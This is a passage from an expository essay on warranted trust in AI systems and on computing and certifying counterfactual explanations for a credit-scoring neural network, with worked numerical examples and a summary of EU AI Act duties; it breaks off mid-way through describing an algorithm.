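Suppose a bank regularly compares the network's past scores with what borrowers later repaid, and shows the results to its loan officers. An officer who trusts the network because of these results has warranted trust, since a worse network would have produced worse results and she would have trusted it less.

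The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had unwarranted trust. Lee and See recount that the cruise ship's automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew didn't intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. After the malfunction, the system could no longer fulfil its contract, but the crew apparently trusted it as much as before. As an example of too little trust, Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. This was unwarranted distrust if the controllers could do the job and the operators rejected them for reasons unrelated to how well they worked.

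Unwarranted trust can turn out well. A developer with a large budget may produce both an accurate model and an attractive interface, and a user who trusts the model because of its interface won't be disappointed. But she would trust an inaccurate model behind the same interface just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls trust appropriate when it matches what the agent can do, and points out that appropriate trust may not be warranted. A survey that finds high trust in a good agent therefore doesn't show whether the trust is warranted. To test this, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, secretly handicapping or improving the agent, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

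Trust can also match an agent's ability on average but be wrong in most individual cases. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability "calibration" and add two other properties. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust varies between the agent's functions and from moment to moment. Suppose a network correctly assesses 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones. An officer who trusts it to the same intermediate degree for every applicant is well calibrated overall, but she will follow it too often for self-employed applicants and too rarely for salaried ones.

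### The argument from unintelligibility

Leofante and Lomuscio claim only that unintelligible outputs make it harder to build systems that people can trust. A stronger claim, that such outputs should block deployment, needs an argument along these lines:

1. Nobody should deploy a neural agent unless the people who depend on it can have warranted trust in it.
2. Warranted trust requires grounds for expecting the agent's outputs to be correct.
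3. Outputs that people can't understand give them no such grounds.
4. So nobody should deploy a neural agent whose outputs people can't understand.

The first premise is reasonable where mistakes have serious consequences, though few people would insist on it for film recommendations. The second fits the causal account fairly well, because the agent's ability can cause a person's trust only through something she can observe, and the obvious candidate is evidence that the outputs are correct.

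Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. Philosophers often state the underlying worry using Paul Humphreys's definition, quoted by Schmidt and Blatt, that a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements. By that definition a spreadsheet is opaque to most of the people who use it, so opacity alone can't be a reason to forbid deployment. The premise is also only that the outputs themselves give no grounds, so the conclusion follows only if nothing else can supply them. There are at least three other possible sources: the agent's record, tests by outsiders, and later checks of the output.

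### Records, tests and checks

Doctors have long relied on evidence that treatments help, even without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain after decades of use. Relying on explanations has sometimes led to harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. An experienced doctor's judgement about a particular patient may also be hard for anyone else to reconstruct. On this view, insisting on an explainable system that is less accurate than an opaque one harms patients for the sake of an explanation that may be wrong.

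Computational reliabilism makes this idea a general theory. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018), arguing that a researcher may believe a simulation's results if a reliable process produced them. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. For a credit-scoring network, this could mean checking the code and comparing predictions with repayments, testing whether small changes in the setup alter the results, checking how similar networks have performed at other banks, and having experienced lenders review the design. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies the theory to medical AI and concludes that reliability can give doctors reasons to trust an algorithm's output even if the algorithm is not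 transparent.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to algorithms in general, and contrasts the two kinds of justification using the example of an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals. A reliabilist would look at how people had built and tested the algorithm, find it unreliable, and reject its verdict. Access to the algorithm's inner workings might seem to justify believing the verdict, but a person can understand how a bad rule reached its conclusion.

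Simulations are an easier case than neural agents, however. A weather simulation implements equations that physicists have tested independently. Nobody has a comparable theory of which applicants repay their loans, so nearly all the evidence that a credit-scoring network is reliable has to come from comparing its outputs with outcomes. In its summary of a reliabilist paper on medicine, the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* adds that the indicators of reliability are still rather unclear, and that justified belief in an output may not be enough to justify acting on it.

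For some tasks, a person can check the output without knowing where it came from. Someone reading a proposed schedule can see whether two meetings are at the same time, and a programmer can run tests on a repaired program. For a few properties of a network, a certificate (a mathematical proof that the property holds for every input in a stated region) can replace individual checks.

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers propose that users question AI agents as they would question a person, and keep doing so for as long as they use them. People can't inspect each other's brains, and the reasons they give for their own behaviour are often plausible stories made up afterwards. Chater and Myers think people trust each other because they test those reasons, by asking what would change if an assumption were different and noticing when today's answer contradicts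 yesterday's. They concede that a capable system might pass every such check and still be unreliable in ways that matter.

These replies refute the third premise as a general claim. An agent's long and relevant record gives people grounds for expecting correct outputs, even if nobody can follow its computation. How much the replies help in a given case depends on whether the record is relevant to that case.

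### Where a good record isn't enough

An agent's record is evidence of how it performs under the conditions in which it earned that record. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on behaviour as essentially trust in the evaluation. The test cases must be correctly labelled and resemble the cases the agent will meet later, conditions must not change too much in the meantime, and the measure of success must reflect the contract that people care about. The Hanabi agents in Bard and colleagues' experiment had excellent records with their own copies, but these records were almost useless for predicting how they would play with anyone else.

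Deploying a system can change the conditions that made its predictions accurate. Researchers trained a neural network to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risks than average. This was correct in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. If a hospital had used the network to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withheld the treatment that made the prediction true. A test on past patients would have counted these predictions as correct. Someone who knew that the network associated asthma with lower risk could have noticed the problem, and the researchers preferred a somewhat less accurate model in which they could see and correct such a weight.

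The record is also incomplete in lending. The bank learns whether an approved applicant repaid but never learns whether a rejected one would have, so it can only estimate how many good customers the network wrongly rejected.

Testing can also miss rare failures. If an agent fails on average once in 1,000 tasks, there is a 37% chance that it will pass 1,000 independent tests without failing. After 300 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). That may be good enough for an adviser whose mistakes do little harm, but not for a delegate with access to someone's bank account or the only copy of their family photos, especially since a delegate's tasks vary so much that the next one may not resemble the tests.

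The remaining rejoinder is the one I'd expect a loan officer to raise — 

that she has to decide about one applicant, while the record describes an average. The bank could break the record down by type of applicant, but it would soon run out of cases. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide applicants into 1,024 groups, so 10,000 past decisions leave about ten in each.

The objections are stronger when a person has less chance to step in. Blackman (2025), reviewing the debate over explainability in medicine, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but no equally good case against every medical AI tool that lacks explainability.

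### When explanation runs out of time

Because of these gaps in the record, people want explanations, but they can't always get them. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that people need trust because explanation is difficult, even when both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. This adds to the usual assumption that explanation leads to trust.

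In their model, the explainer knows $N_R$ concepts, and the listener shares $N_K$ of them. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a shared concept to start from, but doesn't know which ones are shared and has to try them one by one. The expected number of attempts is

$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}.$$

With 300 concepts, this comes to 100 attempts if two are shared, 30 if nine are, and 10 if 29 are. For a given overlap, an explainer who knows more concepts needs more attempts.

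Every attempt takes time, so at some point the two should give up. Suppose they initially consider every amount of overlap between them equally likely. The first attempt then has a 50% chance of success. Each failure should lower their estimate of the overlap, so the chance falls to about one in three for the second attempt and one in four for the third. If the time each attempt takes is worth 30% as much as a successful explanation, they should stop after two failures, even though they almost certainly share something. Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to explain a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to a doctor. The engineer could start from the doctor's habit of seeking second opinions, but may not think of it before the consultation ends.

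The model makes explanation easier than it really is, because the listener accepts any chain of reasoning, however long. It also makes explanation harder, because the explainer has no information about which concepts the listener shares, while a decent teacher usually makes a good first guess. It seems safe to conclude that explanation can fail between willing parties, but how often it fails depends on how good that first guess is.

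The model also explains only why people might fall back on trust, which may be unwarranted. Truong and colleagues worry that a language model's convincing but spurious explanation can lead people to trust the language model and make them less likely to demand real explanations later. They recommend that developers build verifiable track records in specific domains, but this raises the problems with track records discussed earlier.

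### The reliance threshold

A loan officer who has an output in front of her needs to know how likely it is to be right, and how likely it has to be before she should act on it. Let a correct output gain her $g$ and a wrong one cost her $c$, and let not relying on it be worth zero. If the output is right with probability $p$, relying on it pays on average when

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

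Suppose the network recommends approving a loan. A good loan earns the bank 1 unit and a bad one loses 9, so the officer should follow the recommendation only if its chance of being right is above 9/10. If the network is right 85% of the time and she always follows it, the bank averages $0.85 \times 1 - 0.15 \times 9 = -0.50$ units per case, and would do better to ignore it.

How accurate an agent must be to justify relying on it depends on the stakes. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a person estimates the calories in a meal with an agent's help, gaining 10 points for a correct choice and losing 10 for a wrong one. The threshold there is 50%, and following an agent that is right 85% of the time would earn 7 points per meal on average. In the other task, the same accuracy is too low to justify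 reliance.

Now suppose that the credit-scoring network comes with explanations. In 70% of cases, the explanation shows that the score depended mainly on confirmed income, and these recommendations are right 97% of the time. In the other 30%, it shows that the score depended on a thin credit history, and these recommendations are right 57% of the time. The network is no more accurate than before, since $0.7 \times 0.97 + 0.3 \times 0.57 = 0.85$. But the officer can now choose to follow only the recommendations based mainly on confirmed income, which are worth $0.97 - 0.03 \times 9 = 0.70$ each, or 0.49 averaged over all cases.

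| What the officer follows | Share of cases | Right when followed | Value per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recommendation | 100% | 85% | −0.50 |
| None | 0% | – | 0 |
| Those resting on confirmed income | 70% | 97% | +0.49 |
| Only the correct ones (a perfect sorter) | 85% | 100% | +0.85 |

An explanation that makes every recommendation sound sensible, right or wrong, doesn't help her tell which are right. If it persuades her to follow them all, it costs the bank half a unit per case. An explanation that sorts them only weakly doesn't help either. If the groups were right 88% and 78% of the time, both would be below the threshold, and she should still ignore the network. For this decision, an explanation helps only if it separates right outputs from wrong ones well enough to put at least one group above the threshold.

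Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point with a model that is right only half the time. Such a model can still be useful if an explanation shows that it is usually right about one kind of applicant and usually wrong about another, because people then know when to follow it. They also note that a well-calibrated confidence score can have the same effect, so the officer doesn't strictly need to understand the network. She does need to know the 97% and 57% figures. An explanation can show her which one applies to the case in front of her, but the figures themselves can only come from comparing past recommendations of each kind with what happened.

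### What the EU AI Act requires

The officer needs to tell right outputs from wrong ones. An applicant may want to know why the bank rejected her even if the explanation improves nobody's accuracy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both concerns. Its strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness.

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where applicable, they must also describe features that help explain its outputs. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly,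 stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse an output. Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the bank. She can demand one if a decision based on such a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

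These articles require evidence of performance and enough information to interpret individual outputs, but none requires anyone to be able to follow the network's computation from input to output. The philosophical argument leads to roughly the same position. However, the Act sets no figure for how well overseers must tell right outputs from wrong ones, so a bank could provide all the required information to officers who still can't tell them apart.

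The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The right to an explanation covers the same listed uses, so it will presumably have little practical effect before December 2027. Until then, applicants can turn to the EU's data-protection regulation. Verhagen and colleagues note that it already requires organisations to give affected people relevant information about how their algorithms work.

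## How a contrastive explanation is computed

An applicant who asks why the bank refused her loan usually wants to know why it refused the loan rather than approving it. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that why-questions generally have the form "Why P rather than Q?" P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which the person expected instead. People often leave the foil unsaid, but how good an answer is depends on it. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since the heat was a reason to do either.

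A foil also makes the answer shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle", one would have to list everything that makes an animal a beetle. To explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider", it's enough to mention the six legs.

Some philosophers doubt that all why-questions are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think people sometimes ask out of curiosity how something came about, with no alternative in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can deal with contrasts. The dispute hardly matters for a refused loan, where the foil is obvious. But Van Bouwel and Weber also point out that there are different kinds of contrast. The applicant might be asking why the bank refused her and approved her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year,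 and each question needs its own answer.

The foil is an alternative output, while a counterfactual is an altered input that would have led to it. For a network with many possible outputs, such as the traffic-sign network in Leofante and Lomuscio's other case study, someone has to pick the foil before a program can search for a counterfactual. With only two outputs, the foil is always the other one, and the distinction between contrastive and counterfactual explanations becomes less clear, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes.

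### The nearest input with the other output

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations give people a counterfactual instead of a description of the algorithm. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can use this explanation without knowing about the model's weights or layers.

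She would presumably also have got the loan at £90,000, but that is much less useful to know, so most methods look for the smallest change that is enough. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, state the problem in roughly this form:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x,z) \quad\text{such that}\quad f(z)=y',\;\; z\in\text{Plausible},\;\; z\in\text{Actionable}$$

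Here $x$ is the actual input, $d$ a measure of distance, $f(z)$ the network's output for a candidate $z$, and $y'$ the foil. Researchers usually judge the resulting $x'$ by these criteria:

- Validity: the network really does give the foil for $x'$. For a method as a whole, validity is the share of cases in which it succeeds.
- Closeness, or proximity: a common measure is the sum of the changes, $\sum_k |x_k - x'_k|$.
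- Few changes, or sparsity: the number of entries that differ between $x$ and $x'$.
- Realism, or plausibility: $x'$ resembles cases that actually occur. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) measures something close to this with the average distance from $x'$ to its nearest neighbours in the training data.
- Actionability: the person can make the change. She can pay off a debt, but she can't become younger.

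### A network small enough to check by hand

Let income $i$ and debt $d$ both lie between 0 and 1, and let a credit network have two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,i-d),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,d-0.5),\qquad \text{score}=2h_1-h_2-0.5$$

The network approves the loan if the score is at least 0. An applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.4 has $h_1 = 0.1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so her score is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ and the network refuses the loan. If her income were 0.65, $h_1$ would be 0.25 and the score would be 0. The explanation is that the network refused the loan rather than approving it because her income was 0.5 and not 0.65.

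Two other altered applications do just as well.

| Income, debt | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.50, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.575, 0.325 | 0.15 | 0.106 | 2 |

All three have a score of 0. Which one is nearest depends on how we measure distance. Straight-line distance is smallest for the last, which spreads the change over both entries. The sum of changes is the same for all three, and for any other mixture of higher income and lower debt that adds up to 0.15. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that entry typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation). If that is 0.2 for income and 0.1 for debt, the rise in income has a distance of $0.15/0.2 = 0.75$ and the cut in debt has a distance of 1.5, so the method returns the rise in income.

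The choice of distance measure can determine whether the answer is sensible or absurd. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With unweighted straight-line distance, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. With the weighted sum, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed by plausible amounts.

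### Searching with the gradient

Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter and colleagues' method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, so that

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

becomes as small as possible, where $f$ is now the score and $y'$ the score to reach. The squared term penalises missing the target and the other term penalises moving away from the actual input. The program finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

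Suppose the applicant's debt stays at 0.4 and the target is a score of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the best income is 0.525, which gives a score of −0.25. With $\lambda = 10$ it is 0.6375 (score −0.025), and with $\lambda = 100$ it is 0.64875 (score −0.0025). The network would still refuse her in all three cases, because the squared penalty is so small near the target that raising her income further would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty. Setting the target slightly above 0 fixes this. With a target of 0.01 and $\lambda = 100$, the program returns an income of about 0.654, and the network approves.

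The search can also get stuck. For another applicant, with income 0.2 and debt 0.4, both hidden units are at zero, so the score is −0.5 and a small change to either entry leaves it there. The gradient is zero and gives the program no direction to move in, although this applicant too would get the loan with an income of 0.65. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. This makes failure less likely but can't rule it out, and the method doesn't prove that the result is the nearest counterfactual. But it needs little more than the tools used to train the network, so it works even for very large networks.

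### Exact search

A unit that replaces negative values with zero behaves like one of two straight lines, depending on whether it is on or off. A yes-or-no variable can record which, and the rest is then linear. For the first hidden unit, let $a_1$ be 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. Since $i - d$ always lies between −1 and 1, these constraints describe the unit exactly:

$$h_1\ge 0,\quad h_1\ge i-d,\quad h_1\le a_1,\quad h_1\le (i-d)+(1-a_1)$$

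If $a_1 = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $h_1$ to equal $i-d$. If $a_1 = 0$, the first and third force $h_1$ to be 0. The second unit needs a similar set of constraints with its own variable. A standard solver for mixed-integer programs (optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers) minimises the distance, subject to all these constraints and a score of at least 0.

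Our network has only four combinations of on and off, so we can do the solver's work by hand.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Nearest approved application | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.5 | none | – |
| off | on | below −0.5 | none | – |
| on | off | $2(i-d)-0.5$ | 0.65, 0.40 (tied with others) | 0.15 |
| on | on | $2i-3d$ | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.35 |

This proves that no change adding up to less than 0.15 would get the loan approved, which is a stronger result than the gradient search can produce. *CONFEX* (2025) states more generally that exact search returns a valid counterfactual at the smallest possible distance whenever one exists. That counterfactual lies on the boundary, so an income of 0.649 would lead to another refusal. Robust explanations address this weakness.

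The number of combinations doubles with every hidden unit, so a network with 24 hidden units has almost 17 million. Solvers avoid checking most of these by calculating bounds. Suppose neither income nor debt may change by more than 0.05. Then $i - d$ is at most $0.55 - 0.35 = 0.2$, the score is at most −0.1, and the solver can discard the whole area at once. Mohammadi and colleagues begin with a very small area like this, enlarge it until it contains a counterfactual, and then narrow down the distance. An earlier exact method sometimes failed to finish on networks with only 20 units. On three datasets about income, reoffending and credit, Mohammadi and colleagues' method took about as long as gradient-based methods or less. The underlying problem is NP-complete, though, so probably no method can finish in a manageable time on every large network. The encoding also requires units whose functions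 are made of straight-line pieces. A curved function can be used at the output, because the solver can work with the score that goes into it, but not inside the network.

### Choosing a past case

A program can also look through past applications that the network approves and return the one nearest to the applicant's. Suppose the bank has three: income 0.72 with debt 0.38, income 0.55 with debt 0.20, and income 0.90 with debt 0.55. Their differences from the applicant's income and debt add up to 0.24, 0.25 and 0.55, so the program returns the first.

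A past applicant had this combination of income and debt, so the counterfactual is realistic in at least that sense. It is also valid, provided the program checks the network's output rather than relying only on the bank's decision at the time. But it is 60% farther away than necessary, and its distance depends entirely on who has applied before. The search takes little computation because it only compares distances, and it works with any kind of model. A bank would have to be careful about showing one customer's finances to another. A realistic change may also be unachievable, because the past applicant may have been in a very different position in life.

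### Methods in use

According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), most methods return the nearest input that gets a different decision, and they differ mainly in how they define "nearest". Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE (2020) are still standard points of comparison. DiCE looks for several dissimilar counterfactuals at once, using gradients, random search or a genetic algorithm.

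Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 widely used methods on 18 datasets, and no method came out best on every criterion. Wachter's method and CADEX stayed close to the original input but sometimes returned unrealistic cases. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest entries. SACE, a case-based method, gave some of the most realistic counterfactuals, but also some of the most distant from the original input. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which learn a statistical model of the data, were almost always valid and fairly realistic. Computing times ranged from under a second to more than 470 seconds. None of the 14 is an exact search of the kind described above. This suggests that exact search is still mainly a research tool, although the methods chosen for a benchmark are weak evidence of what banks and hospitals use.

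Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) compared an exact method with the popular methods in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. They trained small networks, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, on 21 datasets and explained 3,755 predictions.

| Method (networks only, from Ignatiev and colleagues) | Valid counterfactuals | Entries changed, average | Seconds, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 4.2 |
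| Growing Spheres (random points, farther and farther out) | 3,692 | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Exact | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The exact method was the fastest on average, though its slowest case took almost 28 seconds. Wachter and DiCE had to run once for every alternative class, which lengthened their times. The exact method finds a set of entries such that changing all of them can alter the output but changing only some of them can't. It doesn't search for the nearest counterfactual, and by default it doesn't try to keep the changes small. For our applicant it could return an income of 1. The set isn't always the smallest possible, and DiCE changed fewer entries in about a fifth of the cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exact reasoning is fast enough for small networks, but weaker evidence of how long it takes to find the nearest input.

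The figure of 20 changed entries for Wachter's method is surprising, because Wachter and colleagues recommended their weighted sum for keeping most entries fixed. Their examples had only three and eight entries, and this property may not hold for larger inputs. The setup may also have been different.

### Scores of feature importance

Many explanation tools return a number for each entry instead of an altered input. Shapley values, one common kind, divide the difference between the applicant's score and a reference case's score among the entries. Suppose the reference applicant has income 0.7, debt 0.3 and a score of 0.3. Our applicant's score is 0.6 lower. Lowering income from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the score by 0.4, and raising debt from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces it by 0.2, whichever change we make first. The Shapley values are therefore −0.4 for income and −0.2 for debt.

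These numbers cover every entry, which is an advantage over a counterfactual that mentions only income. But she could take them to mean that income matters twice as much as debt, when a 0.15 cut in debt would get her the loan just as a 0.15 rise in income would. Income gets the larger number only because her income is farther from the reference case than her debt is. She also can't tell from the numbers how large a change would be enough.

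Other tools, such as LIME, fit a simple model to the network's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's and report its slopes. The slopes depend on how wide a range of inputs the tool covers. With debt at 0.4, the score rises by 2 per unit of income between incomes of 0.45 and 0.55, but by an average of only 1.33 between 0.2 and 0.8, because the score is flat at the lower end. Wachter and colleagues found that such local models can give widely varying estimates even with a single variable, and doubted that non-experts could use them safely. They were promoting an alternative, but the figures above support their first point. Importance scores may still be the better starting point for a developer who wants to know which entries the network uses at all.

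### Limits

Many counterfactuals usually fit the same decision. Ignatiev and colleagues counted the counterfactuals that tied for the fewest changed entries in models built from decision trees, where each entry's values fall into a limited number of intervals. The median was 19 and the maximum 17,697, excluding the 428 cases in which the count didn't finish within five minutes. Somebody has to decide which of them the applicant sees. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant, since another equally good one might change it. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which helps, though no short list can cover every dependence.

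A counterfactual also assumes that everything it doesn't mention stays the same. If our applicant raises her income to 0.65 while her debt grows to 0.45, her score is −0.1 and the network refuses her again. Ignatiev and colleagues' method lists the entries that must keep their values to guarantee the new output. For the networks, this list averaged about 20 entries, compared with about two that changed. Entries often change together, for example when someone moves to a better-paid job and loses her record of long employment. Wachter and colleagues left out such causal links because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain.

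The nearest counterfactual may be a case that could never occur. In image recognition, researchers use much the same calculation to produce adversarial examples, pictures with changes that people can barely see but that make a network give a different label. "If these 3,000 pixels had been very slightly darker, the network would have labelled the picture as a different animal" may be true, but people learn little from it. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) claims in its subtitle that counterfactual explanations produce adversarial examples in deep networks. Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic reduces the problem, but how much depends on the program's model of what is realistic, and *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) observes that very few methods give realism priority.

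Even a perfect counterfactual shows the applicant only what would change the output, not how the network computed it. A simpler rule that approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 0.25 would also refuse her, and its nearest counterfactuals for her would be the same as the network's. Her explanation therefore can't distinguish the two, even though the rule would approve someone with income 0.95 and debt 0.65 and the network would refuse them.

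A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the output was right. "With an income of 0.65, the network would have approved you" is true whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan. A counterfactual could have alerted a doctor to how the pneumonia network handled asthma, but only because the doctor would already have known that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

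## Testing and certifying that an explanation is robust

Suppose the applicant from the small credit network follows the bank's advice and tries to raise her income from 0.5 to 0.65. A year later her income is 0.63, and her debt has risen from 0.40 to 0.42. Both values are within 0.02 of what the bank advised, but her score is $2 \times 0.21 - 0.5 = -0.08$, and the network rejects her again.

The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so it leaves her no room for error. On larger networks, as in Leofante's salary example, even a deviation in the direction that seems safe can make a counterfactual fail.

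### Four changes that can undo an explanation

Leofante and Lomuscio use the term "noisy execution" for the applicant's problem of following the advice only approximately. They cite studies which found that people rarely follow such recommendations exactly. An explanation is robust to noisy execution if the network still gives the expected output after any deviation from the advice up to a stated size.

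The bank may also retrain the network before the applicant comes back. If the weight on $h_1$ falls from 2 to 1.9, an income of 0.65 with debt 0.40 scores −0.025, so even an applicant who followed the advice exactly would fail. Leofante's seminar slides, *Robust Explainable AI* (2023), describe the bank's choice between honouring the old advice, which the new data may contradict, and withdrawing it, which would upset the people who acted on it.

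Networks can be equally accurate and still give different decisions for the same person. Suppose the simpler rule from before, that income must exceed debt by at least 0.25, predicts repayment as well as our network does. An applicant with debt 0.65 would need an income of 0.90 under the rule and 0.975 under the network. If the bank uses the rule to advise her and the network to decide, she could raise her income to 0.90 as advised and still be refused the loan.

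Finally, two people with nearly identical applications may receive different explanations. Our applicant could get the loan by raising income by 0.15 or cutting debt by 0.15. Both changes are equally small, so a tiny difference in the data can determine which one the program returns. Either piece of advice would work, but two colleagues who compare their letters from the bank may believe neither.

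### Proving a margin by hand

To protect the applicant against deviations of up to 0.02 in each entry, the bank could advise an income of 0.69 instead of 0.65. Testing a few nearby applications wouldn't prove that 0.69 is enough, since there are infinitely many nearby applications. Interval propagation covers them all at once by passing ranges instead of single numbers through the network.

Her income will be between 0.67 and 0.71 and her debt between 0.38 and 0.42. The difference is smallest when income is at its lowest and debt at its highest:

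$$i-d \in [\,0.67-0.42,\; 0.71-0.38\,] = [0.25,\,0.33]$$

This range is positive, so $h_1$ has the same range. For the other unit, $d-0.5$ lies between −0.12 and −0.08, so $h_2$ is always 0. The score is therefore in

$$[\,2(0.25)-0.5,\; 2(0.33)-0.5\,] = [0,\,0.16]$$

and the network approves every application in the region. This is a certificate for income 0.69 and debt 0.40 with a margin of 0.02. The same calculation for the original advice gives scores between −0.08 and 0.08, and the lowest of these is the score the applicant actually got. (A bank should leave a little more room than this, because the worst case scores exactly 0 and a rounding error could tip it.)

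### Fast bounds and complete verification

Interval propagation takes about as long as running the network twice, but it can miss a margin that exists. Suppose the score had the extra terms

$$\max(0,\,i)\;-\;\max(0,\,i-0.2)\;-\;0.2.$$

For any income above 0.2, the extra terms add up to zero, so none of these applicants' scores change. But interval propagation treats the two units as if they varied independently. With income between 0.67 and 0.71, it bounds the first unit between 0.67 and 0.71 and the second between 0.47 and 0.51, so the extra terms could total anywhere from −0.04 to 0.04. This lowers the bound on the total score from 0 to −0.04, and the method can no longer issue the certificate, even though the network behaves exactly as before.

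Fast bounds of this kind are sound, meaning that any certificate they yield is correct. They are also incomplete, so a failure to yield one could mean either that the advice is fragile or that the bounds are just loose. A better method, symbolic interval propagation, tracks formulas as well as ranges, so that the income in one unit can cancel the income in the other. It would certify the advice here.

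It stops being exact when a unit could be either on or off within the region. If debt could vary between 0.25 and 0.55, for example, $h_2$ would be off for part of that range and on for the rest. A complete verifier splits the region where the unit switches and checks each part separately, or uses a mixed-integer solver, like those that find exact counterfactuals, to handle the two cases. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds an application that violates it.

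Computing time is the difficulty, as in the exact search for counterfactuals, because each unsettled unit can double the number of cases. A wider network has more units to settle, and a larger region leaves more of them unsettled.

### How Leofante and Lomuscio test an explanation

For a counterfactual $x$ with the desired output 1, Leofante and Lomuscio require that

$$f(x')=1 \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with}\quad \max_k |x'_k - x_k| \le \delta.$$

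Each entry may be off by up to $\delta$, and all may be off at once. Researchers who study adversarial examples already called this property local robustness and had written programs to verify it. Leofante and Lomuscio's main theoretical step was to recognize that these programs can also check explanations.

To test an explanation from another method, they therefore give a complete verifier the network, the counterfactual and $\delta$. The verifier either proves the margin or returns a nearby application that the network refuses. In one of their examples, the application was supposed to be approved if one entry rose from 14 to 19.84, but changing four other entries by only 0.2 each brought back the refusal.

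Checking whether the advice is robust is provably coNP-complete. One refused application shows that the advice is fragile, and anyone can confirm the refusal by running the network once. But proving that no such application exists may require ruling out a huge number of cases.

### How they generate certified explanations

The other algorithm starts from the refused application and uses the same verifier twice, for different purposes.

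1. The program asks the verifier whether the network refuses every application within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. If so, no counterfactual exists that close, and the program stops.
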